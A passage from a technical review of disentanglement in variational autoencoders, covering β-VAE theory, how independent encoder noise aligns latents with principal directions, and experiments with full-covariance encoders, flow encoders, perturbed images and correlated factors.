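For β above 1 the objective rises with the reconstruction error D, so training favours a larger error, up to the point where the latent carries no information. At β = 1 the objective is flat, and every error between zero and V is equally good. A decoder with one shared noise variance mostly avoids this problem, because that variance also has to cover all the directions that no latent describes, so it can't match the error in each direction separately.

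Vu and colleagues repeatedly applied the conditions that any stationary point must satisfy, and showed that after n rounds the strength of the encoder's response to the input is at most a constant times β⁻ⁿ. In simulations with 100 observed numbers, ten latents and five factors, all disentanglement scores fell to near zero once β exceeded 1, whether they iterated the equations or trained with a standard optimiser.

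Their remedy, the λβ-VAE, adds λ times the squared reconstruction error to the loss. In the one-direction version, the best error becomes D = (β − 1)/(2λ), and the model keeps a latent if its direction has more variance than that. With β = 4 and λ = 1, the threshold is 1.5, so the directions with variance 9 and 4 are kept. The extra term helps set this threshold, as fixed decoder noise did before.

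Vu and colleagues tested the remedy on dSprites, Shapes3D and the MPI3D photographs, with 15 latents, β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds. They trained each model as a plain β-VAE for 150,000 steps, then for another 50,000 with λ between 0 and 32. With λ at zero, MIG peaked at an intermediate β and then fell on all three datasets, most on MPI3D. When λ was above zero, reconstruction improved and the scores held up at much larger β.

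These image models don't match the theorem, however. They use a Bernoulli decoder, which outputs a probability for each pixel and has no noise variance to learn, and their decline was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden one. With this decoder, adding weight to the reconstruction error is close to lowering β late in training, so it is unclear how much the extra weight adds beyond a good schedule for β. Vu and colleagues accept that preserving information does not make the factors identifiable.

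### Sampled latents and mean latents

Most of these penalties act on the distribution of sampled codes, but the code used after training is the vector of means. To test whether independence in the samples carries over to the means, Locatello and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to each, using 10,000 images per model, and computed its total correlation. A high value is firm evidence of dependence, but a low value is only weak evidence of independence because the method detects only linear dependence.

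Raising β in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE lowered the total correlation of the sampled latents on every image collection, but substantially raised that of the means. A stronger FactorVAE penalty also raised the total correlation of the means, though less. It didn't lower that of the sampled latents, which was low nearly everywhere. The AnnealedVAE's means were very highly correlated. Only DIP-VAE-I kept the means uncorrelated on every collection. DIP-VAE-II did so on some, such as Shapes3D, but not on others, including dSprites and MPI3D.

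The encoder's noise probably explains most of this. Suppose two latents have means with variance 0.05 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds noise of variance 0.95 to each. The sampled latents then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.045, so their total correlation is about 0.001, against 0.83 for the means. A larger β increases the noise relative to the means, as in the linear example, where the noise variance of an active latent is βs/V. A larger β can therefore make the sampled latents look independent without separating what they encode. DIP-VAE-I prevents this by fixing the variance of the means at 1, but DIP-VAE-II does not.

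A model can thus satisfy its regulariser while the code that people actually use becomes more entangled in this statistical sense.

### Choosing the strength

Locatello and colleagues plotted the median score over 50 seeds against regularisation strength and found no strategy for choosing the strength that worked across image collections and metrics. Both the strength and the random seed affected the scores considerably. Several groups have since tried to set the strength automatically or to avoid choosing a single value.

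Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, let the model learn β during training. Writing R for the reconstruction loss and K for the KL term, their loss is

R/a + K/b + a + b

where a and b are learned along with the network, and a/b plays the role of β. The last two terms stop a and b from growing without limit. The learned β came out at 1.39 on dSprites, 1.05 on MPI3D, 2.34 on Falcor3D (renderings of a living room) and 0.95 on Isaac3D (renderings of a robot arm in a kitchen).

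For given R and K, the best a is √R and the best b is √K, so the learned β settles near √(R/K). This value depends on the relative size of the two losses and includes no term for the factors of variation. It also depends on the units of the data. Multiplying the pixel values by ten multiplies R by 100 but the learned β by only 10, although preserving the original balance would take a β 100 times larger.

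The results fit this reading. L-VAE reconstructed images better than a β-VAE with a hand-picked β on all four datasets, but it never beat it on MIG. The two tied at 0.30 on dSprites and 0.16 on MPI3D, and on Isaac3D the β-VAE scored 0.22 and L-VAE 0.17. Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues also used a disentanglement score, which requires labels, to choose the batch size and training length for every method, and they set the number of latents to the number of known factors.

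They were surprised to find that β below 1 sometimes gave better disentanglement, notably on MPI3D. But β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reconstruction loss, so 1 is not a natural dividing line, and I expect the best value to be above 1 in some cases and below it in others. The evidence is also mixed. They reported that disentanglement fell as β increased on Isaac3D, yet in their final comparison there, the model with β = 2 scored 0.22 on MIG and the one with β = 1 scored 0.07.

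*Disentangling Granularity* (Chen, Xiang and Wang, 2025) introduces the β-STCVAE, which divides the latents into equal groups and penalises dependence between groups but not within them. With 12 latents, the groups can have 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 members. The "disentangling granularity" is the group size divided by the largest size available, so here it runs from 1/6 to 1. With groups of one, the β-STCVAE is the same as the β-TCVAE.

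Chen, Xiang and Wang trained more than 100,000 models on five image datasets, with 6 to 20 latents, five network sizes and β at 2, 5 and 10. For each network size they recorded the granularity that gave the best ELBO. As the networks grew, the best granularity fell and then rose in a V shape, and a larger β shifted the curve upwards. They suggest that one latent in a small network can't hold a complete feature, so several must share it, while a medium-sized network can fit a feature into one latent. They also suggest that grouping helps again in large networks because the features these learn are too complex for a single bell curve.

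This explanation is an intuition that they did not test separately, and the V rests on only five network sizes. The ELBO is also an odd guide to disentanglement, because a scrambled code can explain the images equally well. A looser penalty interferes less with the ELBO, which may be why at least one grouping of the latents beat the β-TCVAE in nearly every setting outside dSprites. A factor encoded by a group of latents is not disentangled in the strict sense, which requires one latent per factor.

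Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, avoid committing to one strength by training a single VAE over a whole range. Each training step draws a β between 0 and 1, gives it to the encoder and decoder as an extra input, and maximises

(1 − β) E[log p(x|z)] − β KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

At β = 0 the model is a plain autoencoder, at β = 0.5 it is an ordinary VAE up to the scale of the objective, and at β = 1 the code collapses completely. A value of 0.8 here corresponds to β = 4 in the usual notation. The encoder adds the same amount of noise to every latent, and that amount grows with β.

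Codes from high β give blurred images, so Uppal and colleagues train a second model, a diffusion model, to restore the detail. Diffusion models learn to remove noise in small steps. Here, each step moves a code towards a slightly lower β until it reaches β = 0, where the decoder can produce a sharp image. On photographs of faces, this method achieved an FID of 17.9, against 99.8 for a β-VAE. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

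The gain in disentanglement is much smaller. On Shapes3D the MIG was 0.42, against 0.41 for the FactorVAE, and on Cars3D it was 0.12 against 0.13. Both differences are well within the spread between runs. On MPI3D it was 0.15, above the FactorVAE's 0.10 but below the 0.16 of InfoGAN-CR, which is not based on VAEs. One training run now covers every strength, but someone still has to choose the β at which to read the code.

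## How independent encoder noise lines latents up with factors

Rotating a code that exactly follows the bell-curve prior does not change its total correlation, per-latent KL or DIP-VAE covariance penalties. If nothing else shaped the code, each training run should end at an arbitrary rotation, and a latent would match a factor only by chance. VAEs do somewhat better. On dSprites, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, measured a disentanglement score of 0.21 for a plain VAE and 0.09 for an ordinary autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a prior. They traced the difference to the independent noise that the encoder adds to each latent, as Burgess and colleagues had already suspected. Designers had adopted independent noise mainly because it makes the KL term easy to compute.

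### Why a rotation should make no difference

Rotating a VAE's latent codes doesn't change its ELBO if the decoder rotates them back. Suppose a second model's encoder rotates every code from z to Uz, where U is a rotation matrix, and its decoder reverses the rotation before generating the image. Both models give every image the same probability because rotation leaves the standard Gaussian prior unchanged. The encoder's distribution and the exact posterior rotate together, so the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) also stays the same.

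Rolínek and colleagues proved both statements for any rotationally symmetric prior, without claiming that they were new. So neither maximum likelihood nor the ELBO in its general form gives any reason to expect disentanglement.

The argument assumes that the model allows the rotated encoder, but a standard VAE usually doesn't. Suppose the encoder adds independent noise to two latents, with standard deviation 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. After a 45-degree rotation, the noise in each latent has variance 0.13, and the two noises have a correlation of magnitude 0.92. A diagonal posterior can't represent correlated noise, and the nearest encoder it can represent has a worse ELBO. If the two standard deviations were equal, the noise would be the same in every direction, and the model would allow the rotated encoder. The bias towards particular axes therefore depends on the latents having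 different amounts of noise.

### What the noise costs

Rolínek and colleagues worked out the size of this effect in what they call the polarised regime. In this regime each latent is either passive or active. Passive latents are collapsed ones, which the decoder ignores and which add almost nothing to the KL term. An active latent has a noise variance far below 1. Its σ² is then negligible beside −log σ², and its part of the KL term simplifies to

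½(μ² − log σ² − 1)

For a latent with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, dropping σ² changes the KL by 0.005 out of 3.8. For a whole β-VAE with ten latents, trained on dSprites, the simplified KL came within 3% of the true value early in training and stayed there for the remaining 90.6% of the run.

The squared reconstruction error also splits in two, provided the noise doesn't shift the decoder's average output. One part is the error from decoding the mean code, and a rotation that the decoder undoes leaves it alone. The other part is the extra error that the noise causes. For small noise the decoder is nearly linear around the mean, so noise ε moves the picture by Jε, where J is the decoder Jacobian. Column cⱼ of J is the change in the picture per unit of latent j. Because the noises are independent, the cross terms average to zero, and the expected squared movement is

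noise cost = Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ²

Less noise would reduce this loss but increase the KL term through −log σⱼ². A fair comparison of rotations therefore holds the KL term constant. A rotation doesn't change the length of the mean vector, so this amounts to fixing the sum of log σⱼ², or equivalently the product of the noise levels.

Their example has two latents, three output values and a linear decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths of the columns are 50 and 3, so the noise adds 50σ₁² + 3σ₂² to the expected squared error. If σ₁σ₂ is fixed at 1, the product of these two terms is fixed too, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives σ₁² = 0.24, σ₂² = 4.08 and an added error of 2√150, or about 24.5. (These noise levels are too large for the polarised regime, but a smaller product would scale every added error by the same factor.) The first latent, which affects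 the output much more, gets much less noise.

If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, the squared column lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest loss rises to 52.4. Both latents now affect the output strongly, so noise in either one adds substantial reconstruction error.

The original decoder isn't quite the best one either. At the best noise levels, the loss for two latents is twice the product of the column lengths. That product is never less than the area of the parallelogram the columns span, and equals it only if the columns are perpendicular. Rotation doesn't change the area, which here is √134, so the lowest loss over all rotations is 2√134, or about 23.2. A rotation of about 5 degrees reaches it.

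| Rotation of the latents | Squared column lengths | Dot product of the columns | Lowest noise cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 3 | −4 | 24.5 |
| About 5° | 50.3 and 2.7 | 0 | 23.2 |
| 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 23.5 | 52.4 |

Rotating the latents the last 5 degrees to the best axes removes only about 5% of the loss from noise. The pull towards those axes is strong far away and weak nearby, so a real training run could easily stop a little short.

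### From the example to the theorem

Rolínek and colleagues' theorem extends this to any number of latents and to nonlinear decoders, which they treat as linear around each image's mean code. The problem is to choose a rotation of the latents and a set of noise levels for each training image, so as to minimise the sum over images of the logarithm of the reconstruction error caused by the noise, with the total KL term fixed. Every local minimum is a global minimum, and at every global minimum the columns of each image's decoder Jacobian are orthogonal. For a single image, the same holds without the logarithm. The weight β doesn't affect the conclusion, although a model may need a suitable β to reach the polarised regime.

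The theorem minimises directly over rotations and noise levels, and each image can have its own rotation. A trained VAE has one decoder of limited capacity for all images, and gradient descent adjusts its weights. The theorem therefore shows in which direction the noise pushes a network, but not how far the network moves.

Orthogonal decoder columns help with disentanglement when the factors change the picture in perpendicular directions. In Shapes3D, floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so the change F from the floor and the change W from the wall are perpendicular. Suppose a rotated code has latents proportional to floor plus wall and floor minus wall. Its decoder columns are (F + W)/√2 and (F − W)/√2, and their dot product is (‖F‖² − ‖W‖²)/2. This is zero only if F and W have the same length. Otherwise, the noise gives the rotated code a higher loss than the disentangled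 one.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the exceptional case by training a linear β-VAE on a square of points embedded in three dimensions. When the two factors had the same scale, the disentanglement score averaged 0.51, and four restarts gave four different rotations. Scaling one factor up by 1.2 raised the score to 0.76, and scaling it up by 1.5 raised it to 0.98.

### Linear VAEs and principal components

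Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, call their 2019 argument "technically incomplete" as a proof that linear VAEs perform principal component analysis (PCA). Orthogonality is not enough to prove this, because many decoders have orthogonal columns, and PCA gives the one whose columns point along the directions of greatest variance.

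If two-dimensional data has variance 9 along one principal direction and 1 along the other, the PCA code has one latent for each direction, scaled to variance 1, so the decoder columns have lengths 3 and 1. Another code uses two perpendicular directions turned 30 degrees from these. The variances along them are 7 and 3, so after the same scaling the decoder columns have lengths √7 and √3 and are still orthogonal. Both decoders therefore satisfy the 2019 condition, although the latents in the second code have a correlation of 0.76 in magnitude. Converting one code to the other requires stretching the latents as well as rotating them, and the 2019 theorem covers only rotations.

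With the product of the noise levels fixed at 1, the noise penalty is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 for the PCA code but 2√21, or about 9.2, for the turned one. Zietlow and colleagues proved the general result for linear models. If the reconstructions are fixed and each active latent has variance 1, the decoder with the lowest noise penalty has the principal directions of the data as its columns, up to order and sign. Their proof assumes that the latents have different noise variances.

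Probabilistic PCA, the same model without an encoder, also explains why a linear VAE picks these axes. It fits the data equally well however its latents are rotated, but the exact posterior changes with the rotation. If the variances along the principal directions differ, the posterior covariance is diagonal only when the latents line up with those directions. A diagonal encoder can therefore match the exact posterior only in that alignment, apart from reordering and sign changes.

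Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, trained linear VAEs with either a diagonal or a full-covariance encoder on data from a known Gaussian model. Both learned the correct distribution, but only the diagonal VAE lined its latents up with the independent components. It also learned more slowly, because it had to find one of a few solutions, while the full-covariance VAE could stop at any of infinitely many.

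Zietlow and colleagues acknowledge that the linear theorem gives only an intuition about deep networks. In a nonlinear VAE, the noise affects only a small neighbourhood of each code, so alignment depends on how the data vary locally. They illustrated this with a cloud of points made up of many small clusters. A linear VAE lined up with the overall spread of the cloud, while a nonlinear one lined up with the axes of the clusters.

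### An exact identity, and where it is loose

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, derived an approximate relation between the encoder's covariance and the decoder's derivatives. Allen shows that a slightly fuller version is exact. For a decoder d with bell-curve noise of variance s, the best Gaussian encoder has a covariance Σ for image x that satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs) E[ JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH ]

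where H contains the decoder's second derivatives and the average runs over codes that the encoder samples for x. The entry of JᵀJ in row i and column j is the dot product of columns i and j of the Jacobian. A diagonal encoder can reach this optimum only if the right-hand side is diagonal too, and training can make it so by changing the decoder. Kumar and Poole suggest using the relation deliberately. By choosing which entries of Σ⁻¹ must be zero, a designer could encourage other structures in the Jacobian without the expense of computing it.

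The identity requires only the average over sampled codes to be diagonal, so the columns could overlap one way at one code and the opposite way at another. The two terms inside the average could also cancel each other. The constraint also applies only where the encoder places codes. Allen proposes that this looseness may explain why VAEs disentangle inconsistently, as in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues.

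Allen defines disentanglement as each latent controlling its own independent component of the data, which requires more than orthogonal columns. The length of each column must also depend only on its own latent. Polar coordinates don't meet this second requirement. If a decoder turns a radius and an angle into a ball's position on a field, the two columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular everywhere, but the same change of angle moves the ball further when the radius is larger. Allen argues that diagonal noise encourages this second property only approximately. In his trained dSprites models, JᵀJ was closer to diagonal than the term with the second derivatives.

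In this account, a larger β widens the encoder's distributions, so the averages cover more of the latent space and overlap for neighbouring images. Allen lowered β from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites and obtained both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

### The limit of very small noise

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, calculated the gap between the ELBO and log p(x) for nonlinear decoders when the decoder noise s is very small. Their first step was to prove that the best encoder then inverts the decoder: its mean approaches the code that the decoder would turn into x, and its noise variance shrinks in proportion to s. Earlier work had assumed this without proof. They then showed that, with the best encoder,

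ELBO(x) ≈ log p(x) − [ Σⱼ log ‖cⱼ‖ − log |det J| ]

with an error that vanishes as s goes to zero. The bracket is the logarithm of the product of the column lengths divided by the volume that the columns span. It is zero for orthogonal columns and positive otherwise. Gresele and colleagues had proposed the same quantity a year earlier as an explicit regulariser, on the principle that each factor should influence the data in its own way. A VAE with very little noise therefore applies this regulariser without anyone having added it.

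For the decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), the bracket is ½ log(150/134), or 0.06 nats, when the area of the parallelogram spanned by the columns replaces the determinant. The 45-degree rotation raises it to 0.82 nats.

Since s does not appear in the bracket, the gap doesn't close as the noise vanishes, although an earlier paper had argued that it would. To check, Reizinger and colleagues fixed the decoder at the true generator, whose columns were not orthogonal, and trained only the encoder, for values of 1/s from 10 to 100,000. The ELBO approached the penalised likelihood rather than the ordinary one.

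Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, gives a formula that also covers larger noise. For a locally linear decoder, the extra cost of a diagonal encoder over one with a full covariance is

Δ = ½ [ Σⱼ log Pⱼⱼ − log det P ], with P = I + JᵀJ/s

In a β-VAE, βs replaces s, and the penalty is also multiplied by β when compared with the reconstruction term. The table shows the formula applied to the decoder rotated by 45 degrees, with s = 1 and the decoder held fixed.

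| β | Δ | β × Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.26 |

Measured in units of the reconstruction loss, the penalty for the wrong rotation is largest at an intermediate β. At very large β the exact posterior is close to the prior, which is the same in every direction and so has no preferred axes. This fits the intermediate peak in MIG that Vu and colleagues found, although the loss of information at high β could produce such a peak on its own.

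Reizinger and colleagues also trained an ordinary VAE on small images of a single object with four factors: horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. In the best model, the correlations between the latents and the true factors ranged from 0.93 for size to 0.996 for horizontal position, and they rose during training as the bracket fell. Joshi and colleagues warned that such correlations can be inflated, but this should not matter much with four latents. However, Reizinger and colleagues left out shape and rotation, which are difficult for this kind of model, and chose images that probably met the orthogonality condition. They suspect that Locatello and colleagues' data did not.

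Their theorem requires as many latents as observed values, which is never true for images, and they could not say how small s has to be in practice. They extend the result to β-VAEs in the limit where βs goes to zero, but do not establish whether ordinary settings are close to that limit.

The same effect is a defect for a researcher who mainly wants a good generative model. *Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (2025) derives the near-orthogonality of the columns, describes it as a severe restriction on the decoder, and therefore argues for more flexible encoders.

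### Letting the encoder rotate

If independent noise lines latents up with factors, allowing correlated noise should remove most of the alignment. Rolínek and colleagues tested this by letting a β-VAE output a full covariance matrix for each image, which restores the freedom to rotate the latents. They used β = 4 on dSprites, with five latents for the five factors. Their disentanglement score works like MIG, but replaces mutual information with how well a nearest-neighbour method can predict each factor from a single latent. They also measured the distance to orthogonality, which is how far the decoder Jacobian's rotation of the latents is from a reordering with sign changes. Zero means perfect alignment.

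| Model on dSprites | Disentanglement score | Distance to orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, independent noise | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Plain VAE, independent noise | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Decoder with random weights | – | 1.86 |

With a full covariance and the same weight on the KL term, the β-VAE scored about as low as the autoencoder, and its axes were nearly as arbitrary as those of a random decoder. Among restarts of the ordinary β-VAE, those with better-aligned Jacobians scored higher. But the scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, so many runs were poor even with independent noise. The effect was also weaker on handwritten digits, where the distance to orthogonality was 1.59 for a plain VAE, 1.93 with a full covariance and 2.11 for a random decoder.

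Allen repeated the comparison on dSprites with ten latents and five runs per setting. With diagonal posteriors, MIG and the diagonality of the decoder's derivatives both broadly increased with the regularisation strength β. With full-covariance posteriors, neither showed a clear trend, so raising β seems to help only when the encoder's noise is independent.

Simon and colleagues (2026) went further by replacing the Gaussian encoder of a β-VAE with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that can turn simple noise into a distribution of almost any shape. They kept the rest of the network and the training the same, and trained each model with ten random seeds.

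| Model | dSprites MIG | dSprites DCI | Shapes3D MIG | Shapes3D DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.107 | 0.188 | 0.228 | 0.535 |
| FactorVAE | 0.164 | 0.253 | 0.298 | 0.676 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.178 | 0.296 | 0.290 | 0.654 |
| β-VAE with a flow encoder | 0.044 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.184 |

MIG on dSprites and DCI disentanglement on Shapes3D both fell by more than half. The ordinary β-VAE's scores varied widely between seeds (its DCI on Shapes3D had a standard deviation of 0.30), but the flow encoder's scores were consistently low, at 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

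### Total correlation or independent noise

The FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE both rest on the older explanation that VAEs disentangle because the KL term contains total correlation and so pushes the latents towards independence. Simon and colleagues point out that, by this explanation, a flow encoder should have helped, because it can match the prior more closely and so should make the latents more independent. Instead, the disentanglement scores fell.

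Their other argument concerns normalizing flows used as complete models, without a separate encoder and decoder. Such a flow turns each image x into a code z by an invertible function, and training maximises the exact probability of the data under a standard bell-curve prior. Because the function is invertible, no information is lost, and the average loss is

average of −log p(x) = constant + KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

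The constant is the entropy of the data, and the next term is total correlation. A flow therefore has the same pressure towards independent latents as a VAE, but without the penalty on mutual information. Standard flows still don't produce disentangled codes. Theorem 1 gives us reason to expect this, since the scrambled code f(z) also has zero total correlation.

Simon and colleagues compared the models on synthetic data with six independent factors. An ordinary flow had a MIG of 0.08, a VAE 0.20 and a β-TCVAE 0.33. A flow with an added penalty on non-orthogonal Jacobian columns, the same bracketed term as in Reizinger and colleagues' result, scored 0.61. The generators in this test were all built to have Jacobians with orthogonal columns, which favoured the penalty. Nobody can yet train with the penalty on images, because calculating the full Jacobian at every step takes too much computation.

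The evidence against total correlation as the sole cause of this alignment is strong. Every successful method built on total correlation, including FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, also used independent encoder noise. Chen and colleagues found that MIG rose as total correlation fell, but all of their models had independent noise, which could have been partly responsible. The full-covariance and flow experiments removed this noise in different ways, and scores dropped in both. The flow experiment is harder to interpret because a flow encoder also changes the shape of the noise and has no simple mean to use as the code. A full covariance changes little except the freedom to rotate, so the result of Rolínek and colleagues is the better test of the mechanism, though on a small scale.

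Independence probably still matters. The β-TCVAE and the FactorVAE beat the β-VAE on both data sets in the table, and Rolínek and colleagues thought it sensible that later methods added terms encouraging independence, because the mechanism they describe picks out sources of variance and doesn't directly encourage independent latents. But these methods also penalise mutual information less than a β-VAE with a high β does, and part of their advantage may come from keeping more information in the code. Simon and colleagues conclude that a VAE needs pressure from both the prior, which acts on the whole data set, and the encoder's noise, which acts around each image.

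Even the two together don't guarantee that an axis corresponds to a factor. Kalinin describes data in which objects belong to separate classes and also vary continuously within each class. Encoding the class on the same axis as the continuous variation can result in a lower loss than using a separate axis for the class. The code then lines up with the axes, and its decoder columns can be perpendicular, but one latent carries both the class and the continuous factor.

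## What happens when the data do not fit the bias

Independent encoder noise aligns the latents with the directions in which the images vary most. These directions match the factors only if the images have the right structure, as those in dSprites and Shapes3D mostly do. Zietlow and colleagues suspected that this match explains the success of all VAE-based methods. They tested this by removing the match without changing the factors.

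### Changing the images and keeping the factors

Their procedure has four steps:

  1. Train a β-VAE from many random seeds and keep the runs with the highest and lowest MIG. Both codes allow good reconstructions, but one is disentangled and the other is entangled.

  2. Freeze the two encoders and keep feeding them the original images, so that the codes stay fixed.

  3. Train another network that takes an image's true factors, squeezes them into a single number, and outputs a faint pattern to add to the image. Meanwhile, two decoders learn to rebuild the changed image, one from each code. The training favours patterns that the entangled code reconstructs well and the disentangled code reconstructs badly.

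  4. Add the patterns to every image and train new models from scratch on the result.

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and none changes by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. Every combination of factors still occurs exactly once. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues also trained models on images with random noise of the same maximum size.

The comparison covers four VAE-based methods and permutation contrastive learning (PCL), which is not a VAE. PCL and one of the VAEs, SlowVAE, also use the order of images in a sequence. The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds, with as many latents as factors.

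| Method | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, changed | Shapes3D, noise | dSprites, original | dSprites, changed | dSprites, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

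On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's MIG fell almost to that of an ordinary autoencoder (0.06), whose axes are arbitrary. Random noise did not lower MIG on this dataset, so the structure of the patterns must have caused the drop. PCL's score hardly changed, which suggests that the factors could still be recovered. SlowVAE's drop is more surprising because the method comes with a proof that its factors are identifiable. In practice, it seems to have relied on the same convenient structure as the others.

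The dSprites results are weaker. Noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score by more than half as much as the patterns did, and it lowered the FactorVAE's score more than the patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small differences between dSprites images, which let noise hide minor factors such as orientation. The results are also less clear-cut on DCI disentanglement than on MIG. On Shapes3D, the patterns lowered the β-VAE's DCI score from 0.73 to 0.43, but noise also lowered it, to 0.56.

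The researchers searched over regularisation strengths for each method, since a different strength might have prevented the drop in performance. Raising the strength a lot did recover some of the lost performance on Shapes3D, but only once the models were shutting off necessary latents. A model with six latents for six factors can't represent all the factors if one latent is off.

### Why a faint pattern can be enough

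A small change in the data can make a linear model mix independent factors. Suppose size and brightness are independent and affect different pixels, with size adding variance 1 to the image and brightness adding 0.96. PCA, which a linear VAE reproduces, gives each factor its own axis. Suppose the images also contain a faint pattern in other pixels, with variance 0.1 and an intensity that follows the sum of size and brightness. The total variance rises by only 5%, but the principal axes turn by 34 degrees and each latent now mixes the two factors.

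If brightness had added only 0.5, the same pattern would have turned the axes by less than 6 degrees. So the bias is fragile when two factors have effects of similar size on the pixels, and fairly robust otherwise.

Even on the original Shapes3D images, the entangled β-VAEs that Zietlow and colleagues inspected mixed wall colour and orientation in much the same way. In a plane of two latents, the angle encoded colour and the distance from the centre encoded orientation. The patterns added to the images therefore strengthened an alternative encoding that some training runs already produced.

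Zietlow and colleagues designed this as a deliberate attack, using the true factors to make the patterns and labels to choose which code to favour. The experiment shows that VAEs depend on a property of the images that can disappear while the factors stay the same. They did not estimate how often natural images lack that property, and they left open whether real data reliably have it.

### When pixel distance does not follow the factors

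Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Because the encoder adds noise, the decoder sometimes receives a code that belongs to a neighbouring image. This mistake adds least to the reconstruction loss when the two images look similar, so training places images with small pixel differences close together. In the usual test images, these differences tend to grow as a factor changes further. For example, a heart in dSprites overlaps its old position less as it moves away, until it no longer overlaps at all.

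In the XYSquares dataset, a person would find the factors obvious, but a loss that compares pixels gives no information about which positions of a square are close together. Each 64 × 64 image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. Each square can take eight positions across and eight down, which gives six factors and 262,144 images. The positions don't overlap, so moving a square always changes 128 of the image's 12,288 colour values, whether it moves one place or seven.

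The β-VAE did extremely badly on XYSquares, as did the Ada-GVAE, a VAE that trains on pairs of images known to share some factors. Scores improved when Michlo and colleagues moved the positions closer together so that they overlapped. Scores also improved on the original images when the loss compared blurred copies of the image and its reconstruction as well as the sharp ones. Blurring spreads each square over a wide area, so a square that moves further produces a larger error.

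Michlo and colleagues conclude that VAEs disentangle largely by accident and that the field's focus on regularisers is misplaced. The first claim is reasonable, but the second goes too far. As they point out, rotating a code leaves all the distances within it unchanged, so pixel distances can't determine which axes a model uses. Using the same dSprites images, Rolínek and colleagues removed most of the alignment by letting the encoder's noise be correlated. Both the images and the uncorrelated noise seem necessary for disentanglement.

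The blurred loss also doesn't count as a fully unsupervised fix, because someone has to know that position matters in order to choose it.

### Correlated factors

In all the experiments so far, the factors were independent, but real factors are often correlated. Tall people, for example, tend to have long feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studied how such correlations affect the methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared.

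Theory suggests that a VAE will have trouble learning correlated factors as separate latents. Suppose that size s and brightness b both follow standard normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.9. The latents are independent under a VAE's prior, so a model with one latent for each factor would generate many large dark objects and small bright ones, which are rare in the data. This lowers its log-likelihood by at least 0.83 nats per image, the total correlation of the two factors. But the sum and difference of s and b are uncorrelated, so a model that uses these as its latents, each rescaled to variance 1, matches the prior exactly and avoids this loss.

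Träuble and colleagues proved the general version. If the factors are dependent but the prior treats them as independent, only an entangled code can reach the best possible likelihood. This is worse than the case in Theorem 1, where disentangled and entangled codes reach the same likelihood, because the objective now favours the entangled code.

To test this, they made five datasets from dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, each with one correlated pair of factors. They drew the pair with probability proportional to

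exp( −(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2w² )

where α puts the two factors on the same scale and w, measured as a fraction of the factors' range, sets how far a pair can stray from the line. A smaller w means a stronger correlation. They trained the same six methods at six strengths with five seeds, for 2,880 models without supervision.

With strong correlation, one latent typically followed the line along which the two factors rise together and another followed the smaller departures from it, as the sum-and-difference argument predicts. Träuble and colleagues measured this with a pairwise entanglement score, which rises as two factors share latents more heavily. On the Shapes3D images with correlated size and orientation, the score for that pair was 0.38 at w = 0.2, 0.26 at 0.4 and 0.13 at 0.7, against 0.08 with no correlation. The median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was smaller on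 dSprites (0.17 against 0.11) and MPI3D (0.20 against 0.16), but it appeared for all six regularisers.

The usual scores, MIG and DCI disentanglement over all the factors, hid this problem. They showed no clear trend with correlation, partly because they average over many factors and only two were affected. When Träuble and colleagues recomputed the scores for the correlated pair alone, only DCI disentanglement showed the problem clearly.

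Encoding a real correlation between two factors is not a failure if the goal is to generate more data of the same kind. It is a problem if people want to change one factor while holding the other fixed, or to use the code where the correlation no longer holds. It can also make predictions unfair. If one factor is a protected characteristic, a predictor that uses the shared latents also uses information about that characteristic. In these models, unfairness between the two factors rose with their correlation.

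### How much supervision corrects it

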